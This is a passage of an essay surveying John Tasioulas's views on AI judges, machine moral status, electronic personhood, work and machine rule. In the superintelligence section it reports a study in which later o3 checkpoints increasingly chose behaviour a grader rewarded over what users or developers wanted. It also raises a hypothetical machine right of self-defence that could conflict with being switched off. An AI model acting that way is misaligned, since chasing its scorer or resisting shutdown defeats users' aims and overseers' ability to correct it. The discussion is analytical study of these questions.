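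Even a machine whose decisions could be fully explained would lack what Tasioulas calls answerability. A human judge commits himself to the law and to a particular ruling, and can be made to answer for both. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas thinks they have grasped something valuable. He accepts that the people who design and adopt a program are answerable for it to everyone it affects, but none of them has considered the individual case and taken responsibility for its outcome.

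Tasioulas also appeals to reciprocity. Citizens guide their conduct by the same law that judges apply, and in a trial the parties offer reasons to the judge, who offers reasons in return. A machine without rational autonomy cannot take part in this exchange, even if all its rulings are correct.

### Noise, better decisions and juries

Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony are more worried about what they call "noise", meaning unwanted variation in human judgment. Their most striking example comes from the American asylum system. Among judges who received their cases at random, one admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Sunstein argues that an algorithm would treat identical applications identically, whatever the day of the week. (This is true of a program that is fixed, but not of a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random.)

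Tasioulas answers that a consistent program may be consistently wrong, as Sunstein admits, and that discretion produces noise only when judges fail to respond to good reasons. But if one judge admits 5 per cent of applicants and another admits 88 per cent of similar ones, they cannot both be responding to good reasons. An asylum seeker who is assigned the harshest judge gains very little from reciprocity, and Tasioulas says that its value may shrink or vanish when decisions are systematically out of line with the law. Asylum is therefore one of the hardest cases for his position, though it does not yet justify replacing judges, since Sunstein and his co-authors mostly recommend algorithms as aids.

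The legal scholar Aziz Huq goes further and rejects a right to a human decision, an argument Cary Coglianese sets out sympathetically in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. Huq thinks that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them, and that the remedy for a flawed machine is usually a better machine. Human officials often give no reasons either, as when police stop somebody in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. Huq also disputes the appeal to dignity, because a defendant may find it more degrading to have his faults aired before a powerful stranger who may dislike him than to have an impersonal program handle the case.

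Tasioulas's general reply to critics who say he compares real machines with ideal judges is that human judges may fall short, but they are at least capable of explanation, answerability and reciprocity, which gives people something to hope for. That hope is little comfort to a defendant whom an overworked judge sentences in a few minutes. Tasioulas does not address Huq's point about humiliation, and his own example of an elderly person who is less embarrassed to be bathed by a robot carer lends it some support. But a criminal trial, unlike bathing, is supposed to call somebody to account, so some exposure to the judgment of others is part of its purpose.

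In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal is broadly sympathetic to his analysis, but she observes that juries give no reasons either. Nobody can check whether jurors followed the judge's directions, yet the public accepts their verdicts. In the chapter, Tasioulas describes the jury as a way of widening reciprocity, because it lets ordinary citizens share in judging. This is a plausible account of why people value juries, but if a verdict without reasons can still respect the defendant, explanation is not indispensable, and his case has to rest more heavily on who decides. Stern suggests something similar when she attributes the difficulty to the absence of a human and moral framework.

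In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka bases her whole argument on who makes the decision. She thinks a grave decision requires a moral agent who endorses it for the particular person affected and appreciates what it will do to that person's life. Without such an agent, even a correct decision denies people the respect they are due simply as human beings. She applies this to doctors too, who have duties to their own patients. This need not contradict what Tasioulas says about cancer, since a program could find the tumour and a doctor could take responsibility for the treatment.

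Susienka also thinks that those who hand over such decisions harm themselves, because judges and citizens who no longer have to apply the law may stop asking whether it is just. A judge who gets through a long list of cases without thinking about the defendants also fails her standard, as a machine does. She doubts that a right to override the machine would help much, because supervisors under pressure will seldom use it.

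### The law in late 2026

European Union law partly establishes a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Consent is one of several exceptions, but an employer who relies on it must still provide human intervention on request. This would give Tasioulas's applicant, whose application no person reads, something close to what he lacks, provided he knows to ask for it.

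The United States has no general equivalent. In 2022 the White House said in a blueprint that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative "where appropriate". The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* treats this as a sign of an emerging human right, but the blueprint never had the force of law. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. Both also require employers to tell applicants about the technology. These laws address the kind of unfairness found in COMPAS, but neither entitles applicants to have a person read their application.

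Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, so it misses most AI in courts, which assists human judges. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the part such a tool played in a decision. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which include tools for judges and recruiters, were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

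No treaty expressly guarantees a human judge. Mohammad Owais Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (2026), argues that the right to a fair trial already implies a right to a human judge, but notes that European courts have not had to rule on an AI judge. The UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges, Margaret Satterthwaite, has concluded that an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge, though her reports do not bind states. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider a COMPAS score at sentencing if it does not determine the sentence.

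Rules of this kind depend on judges being willing to disagree with the machine. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2024) of England and Wales reported one speaker's warning that European and French restrictions on automated decisions are easy to evade, because a machine can do the calculation and then "advise" a human what to decide. He expected economic pressure to leave people no time to question the advice. Stern cites reports that a system called Phoenix drafts judgments in some Chinese courts for judges to review and sign. Courts had used it in more than 15,000 cases by April 2025.

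## Human-level machines as persons, workers and rulers

Tasioulas asks whether machines that could match people at almost everything might have rights, what work they would leave for human beings, and whether they should govern. He dealt with these questions briefly in 2019 because he thought general AI was very remote.

### How remote is general AI?

Recent developments have undermined that forecast. An internal OpenAI model has disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). Anthropic's Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Models like these no longer fit Tasioulas's category of narrow AI.

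Many researchers also now expect human-level AI sooner than they once did. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reported that Hassabis and many others believed it would perhaps arrive this decade. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that he expected it within two to three years. Hassabis has a company to promote, but his standard is demanding, since he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A November 2026 report by the research group Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gives some reason for caution. It reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. General AI may therefore not have arrived, but planning as if it were very remote is no longer sensible.

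Tasioulas does not like to make predictions, according to the University of Oxford's *Embedding philosophy in the ethics of AI*, and his later remarks are mostly about what AI is rather than when it will improve. In 2022 he still wrote of "serious doubt" that general AI would emerge within any realistically foreseeable time. In his 2025 TEDxAthens talk, *Why AI Is A Threat*, he warned that companies pursuing general AI have an incentive to declare success by lowering their idea of what a human being is. In *The classical key to the AI revolution*, a December 2025 essay, he argues that large language models lack anything like the human capacity for understanding, communication or rational autonomous choice.

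His warning about moving the goalposts is a good one, but people can also move them in the other direction by redefining understanding each time a machine passes a test. As evidence, he says in the talk that AI systems confuse a cat with a skateboard, but that is the kind of mistake image classifiers used to make and a poor guide to the models of 2026.

General ability is different from rational autonomy, since a machine might do every job better than any person and still never choose an ultimate goal for itself. The difference matters because Tasioulas's arguments about work require only that machines have general ability, whereas his argument about moral status depends on rational autonomy. Recent progress in AI counts heavily against what he predicted about ability, but much less against what he said about autonomy.

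### Moral status

Tasioulas doubts that an artefact made for human ends can have rights, but his doubt would not extend to a machine that came close to the human capacity for rational autonomy. There would be a case for giving such a machine rights and responsibilities comparable to a person's, perhaps including a right of self-defence that could justify harming or killing a human who threatened it. Such rights could conflict with a company's expectation that it can switch its models off.

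The appeal to a machine's origin is weak. A couple may have a child to help on the farm or to provide bone marrow for a sick sibling, and that child has the same rights as any other. Tasioulas could reply that manufacturers fix what a machine is for, whereas parents cannot fix what a child's life is for. But then the argument depends on whether a being can choose its own ends, not on why it was made, as his own concession about rational autonomy implies. The fact that someone built a machine for a purpose is at most evidence that it has no ends of its own.

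Rational autonomy is also too strict a test of whether a being matters at all. A philosopher quoted in The Irish Times' *Meet the philosopher who thinks AI ought to have the same moral rights as humans* (2025) compares a rock, a chicken and a human being. A rock has no moral significance. It is wrong to set a chicken on fire to watch it suffer, but he thinks people may humanely slaughter a chicken for food, though not a human. He attributes the difference to cognitive powers, and concludes that anything with the powers of an adult human would share our high moral standing. The comparison does not quite establish this, because humans differ from chickens in how deeply they can suffer as well as in how they think, and a machine might match our thinking without feeling anything.

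Tasioulas does not have to think that moral status requires rational autonomy, a view for which the chicken is still a problem. In his 2022 essay he allows that non-human animals may have a distinct kind of dignity, and criticises the habit of valuing them only for their use to people. To be consistent, he should say that rational autonomy would give a machine a status like ours, while sentience, the capacity to feel, would be enough for a lesser one. A machine that could suffer would then have a claim not to be treated cruelly, even if it never chose a goal.

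Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine can suffer. Biologicists, as Schwitzgebel and Pober call them in *New Paper in Draft* (2026), think consciousness depends on biological details, whereas functionalists think the right organisation is enough, whatever the material. Schwitzgebel and Pober approach the dispute through a "Copernican" principle, that we shouldn't assume human beings have a specially favoured position. In earlier work they argued that human-like speech is weak evidence of consciousness in a machine built to imitate it. Some companies already act on this uncertainty. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters.

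Tasioulas also mentions the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people will put computers into their bodies and brains until they are more machine than animal. In 2019 Tasioulas reported this neutrally, as something that might one day erase the line between human and machine. By the TEDxAthens talk he was calling transhumanism, the movement to transcend human nature, a path to "species suicide", because he thinks a good life consists in exercising distinctively human capacities. This objection to becoming a cyborg gives no reason to deny rights to someone who has become one.

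### Electronic persons and the deodand

Legal personality doesn't depend on moral status. A company can own property, sign contracts and defend a lawsuit, though nobody thinks it can suffer. Tasioulas would decide whether to grant legal personality to machines by weighing the benefits and burdens for human beings and any other creatures that matter morally. A machine could have far fewer legal rights and duties than a person, and a self-driving car might have different ones from a medical robot. He finds the case for legal personality more plausible for bottom-up systems, because the makers, owners or users of a predictable machine can reasonably be held responsible for what it does.

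In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The other options it listed included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One attraction of electronic personhood is that it could help victims get compensation. Suppose a delivery robot that learns from experience knocks down a pedestrian, and neither its maker nor its owner has been obviously careless. If the robot were a legal person with assets or insurance, the pedestrian could claim against it without proving that any human was at fault.

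Tasioulas compares the proposal with the deodand of English common law, under which an animal or object that caused harm was forfeit even if its owner had done nothing wrong. He says the object's value could then compensate the victims, and that no-fault liability and insurance schemes replaced the doctrine in the nineteenth century. In fact, the deodand applied to deaths, and the forfeited value went to the Crown, which did not have to pass it on to the family. Juries revived it against the railways, and after a fatal crash at Sonning in 1841 one jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons. Parliament abolished the doctrine in 1846 and in the same year allowed bereaved families to sue, but only if they could show a wrongful act or neglect; no-fault compensation came later.

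The comparison also shows what is wrong with electronic persons, which could protect a robot's owner, whereas a deodand took money from the owner. A manufacturer might put its riskiest robots into legal persons with almost no assets and leave victims to sue those. Tasioulas takes this concern from the critics Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, who also ask how a robot would pay. The robot might need a bank account, or the successful litigant might receive the robot itself. The robot would often be useless as compensation, since a copy of a program costs almost nothing and may do millions of pounds' worth of damage. Tasioulas does not regard these objections as conclusive, and compulsory insurance would answer some of them. But if the insurance pays the victim, it is unclear what the robot's legal personality adds.

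European lawmakers reached much the same conclusion. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personality in 2018, and the Commission never proposed it. In October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU instead revised its rules on defective products. The new directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. A court may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one.

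That presumption is a less strict way to handle traceability than Tasioulas's, since he is reluctant to permit any machine whose behaviour investigators cannot explain. Under the directive a company may sell such a machine, but it risks having to pay compensation when nobody can explain an accident. This gives the company a financial reason to make its products traceable, while still letting it sell a safe but opaque one. The directive does little for criminal law, however, because making a company pay does not establish who deserves blame.

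Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for machines, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from marrying or owning property, and keep humans responsible for any harm the systems cause. The rule about responsibility is sensible and addresses the worry that makers will escape liability. But a legislature cannot settle by vote whether AI systems are sentient.

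### Work and achievement

Machines could take people's jobs even without having rights or feelings. In 2019 Tasioulas cited an estimate that up to half of American jobs were at risk, but noted that economists disagreed and that earlier technologies had created jobs nobody foresaw. A universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone, could replace lost wages. He doubts it could replace the accomplishment and self-worth people get from work, the responsibility and self-discipline they learn there, or the company of colleagues.

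Tasioulas gives the theory behind this in his 2022 essay. He argues that well-being consists largely in taking part successfully in valuable pursuits, rather than in an end state such as pleasure, which a government could produce by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. For most people in modern societies, the workplace is one of the main places to take part in such pursuits, whereas he says a basic income involves only the "passive receipt of a benefit". This is slightly unfair, because people who receive the money passively can still use it to pursue something valuable, such as caring for a parent or running a choir. His argument shows that an income is not enough, which many supporters of a basic income would accept.

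Tasioulas (2024), in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, identifies achievement as the core value of work. He means using human powers to meet a difficult challenge for a worthwhile end, and the value grows with the difficulty of the challenge and the worth of the end. Drudgery offers little achievement, and he would let robots do very dangerous or disagreeable jobs, although he suspects that academics underrate work that needs no degree. If AI takes most jobs, this source of achievement disappears. If governments protect jobs by restricting AI, workers may feel like people given invented jobs in the Soviet Union, because they will know a machine could do the same work far more efficiently. *All Play and No Work?* extends the worry to scientific research, philosophy and art, which people value for their own sake and not just for the salary.

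A better machine does not obviously destroy achievement. Hurka and Tasioulas had earlier discussed the philosopher Bernard Suits's account of games, in which the rules forbid the most efficient means to the goal. Golfers must use clubs to get the ball into the hole, although it would be simpler to walk over and drop it in. People don't think less of a good round for that reason, and they still admire chess players who would lose to a phone. Work is different because somebody else usually needs the result. A doctor who insisted on reading scans unaided when a program was more accurate would be putting personal achievement ahead of the patients' health.

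With the machine available, the doctor mainly loses the chance to be needed. Diagnosing without the program would be just as difficult and the patient's health just as worthwhile, so an unaided diagnosis could still be an achievement on Tasioulas's definition, but nobody would have reason to want it. John Danaher argues more optimistically, in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019), that a life without work, spent largely in play, need not be meaningless. Tasioulas has some reason to agree, since he holds that achievement in a game depends on an independent good, typically play itself. But play does not obviously give citizens the self-esteem that he says they get from work, which lets them look one another in the eye as equals.

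There may also be more paid work left than Tasioulas fears. *What will remain for people to do* gives reasons why some of it would survive even if AI were more productive at every task. One is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can read 100 scans or give 10 haircuts, while a person can read 2 scans or give 5 haircuts. In the time it takes to give one haircut, the machine could read 10 scans, and the person could read less than half of one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the haircuts to the person. If machines become cheap and plentiful, though, the barber's wage may fall below what anyone can live on.

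People may also prefer a human to do certain jobs, or think that some decisions morally require a human, as Tasioulas thinks of criminal sentencing. These jobs would not be pointless, because a machine could not provide exactly what the customer or the defendant wanted, but there would be unlikely to be enough of them for everybody.

Tasioulas would rather have AI assist workers than replace them, in ways that make their jobs more challenging and less repetitive. His worry about lost skills complicates that plan, because a pilot or doctor who mostly watches a machine may be unable to take over in an emergency, which also makes them a poor supervisor. He also fears that people will rely on machines to choose their food, newspapers and political parties, and that their lives will come to reflect whatever considerations the machines handle best. The resulting choices might be no worse, but people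 would deliberate less about them, which matters if taking part in such decisions is much of what makes a life go well.

### Would a superintelligence understand morality?

The physicist Stephen Hawking feared that a superintelligent machine whose goals differed from ours could be a worse danger than dependence. He compared humanity to ants whose anthill is flooded for a hydroelectric scheme by an engineer who has nothing against them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett dismissed such talk on the ground that "we're making tools not colleagues". That described the software of 2019 better than it describes agents that carry out a day's work on their own, and even a powerful tool could do what Hawking described if its goal were badly specified.

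Tasioulas also replies that if machines develop truly superhuman abilities, these might include the ability to reason about morality and conform to it. He considers a conception of intelligence impoverished if it counts only skill in achieving goals, regardless of their worth. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *Superintelligence* (2014), holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have making paper clips as its only final goal.

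This dispute is partly about the word "intelligent". Even if Tasioulas does not call the paper-clip machine intelligent, it can still outwit everyone who tries to stop it. The substantive question is whether a being that understood morality would also care about it. Understanding does not guarantee good conduct in human beings, since confidence tricksters often know very well what they owe their victims. Tasioulas himself doubts that machines without a human nature would give much weight to anything we could recognise as moral considerations.

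An experiment on existing models gives Bostrom modest support. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and it included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one behaviour and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behaviour they had been taught the grader would reward.

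More training thus made the model more inclined to please whoever scored it, which we wouldn't expect if good motives came automatically with greater ability. But the grader's wishes need not be immoral, developers normally add safety training, and o3 was far from superhuman. The result doesn't rule out that a much more capable machine would reason its way to morality, but it suggests that nobody should count on this happening unaided.

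Tasioulas no longer seems to count on it either. In the December 2025 essay he writes that AI's intelligence, potentially even superintelligence, is narrowly instrumental and cannot grasp worthwhile values. This gives up the reassurance he offered in 2019 and brings him closer to Hawking, who feared a machine that is extremely good at reaching goals but cannot grasp values. Yet in *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders* he calls worries about existential risk "highly speculative" and complains that they draw attention from other concerns and help experts to sideline ordinary citizens. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) treats the Distraction Argument as one of three common objections to taking such risks seriously. That argument may be fair as a complaint about politics, but it doesn't show that the danger isn't real.

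### Just and benevolent machine rulers

Even if machines turn out to be far wiser and kinder than any human, as optimists expect, Tasioulas thinks there would still be a case for calling rule by them a betrayal of human interests. The machines might rule by principles that few or no people could grasp, contrary to the Enlightenment ideal that people should be able to understand and approve the standards they live under. Their rule would also undermine the freedom of individuals to run their own lives and of communities to govern themselves. More tentatively, he draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams to suggest that rule by another species would violate loyalty to our own.

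An obvious reply is that better government might justify the loss of democratic self-rule. People living through famine or civil war could reasonably prefer a wise machine to a free but disastrous parliament. Tasioulas accepts similar trade-offs elsewhere, as when he says that accuracy may be all that matters in cancer diagnosis. He also defends democracy partly because it delivers peace and prosperity better than other systems do. If a machine delivered them better still, that part of his defence would become a reason to prefer the machine. Voters may not agree with him either, since in a poll he cited in 2022, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI.

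The objection from intelligibility is easier to answer. Most citizens couldn't follow the models a central bank uses to set interest rates, but they can understand its aims and see whether prices rise. A wise machine could presumably explain itself at least that well. The objection from self-government is stronger, because citizens can elect politicians who will change the bank's mandate. If they could dismiss the machine as easily, they would arguably still be governing themselves, with the machine as an unusually able civil servant. Otherwise, their freedom would depend on its continuing goodwill, even if it ruled mildly.

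This also counts against the compromise Tasioulas proposes, in which benign super-machines let humans choose their own path and enforce only a minimal set of norms against the most devastating errors, because the machines would decide which errors counted as devastating. People would be independent only as long as the machines allowed it, though they might still find this an excellent arrangement, particularly if it prevented nuclear war.

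Some enthusiasts want a more modest kind of machine government, in which AI collects every citizen's preferences and picks the option with the most support. In the 2025 essay, Tasioulas objects that democracy depends on people's considered judgments about the common good, not their raw preferences. He adds that even if a machine could identify those judgments, citizens might not have formed them by debating as equals, and nobody would have made the decision or be accountable for it. He would rather use AI to help citizens deliberate. His example is Taiwan, where people used the online platform Pol.is to debate how the government should treat Uber, and their conclusions informed legislation.
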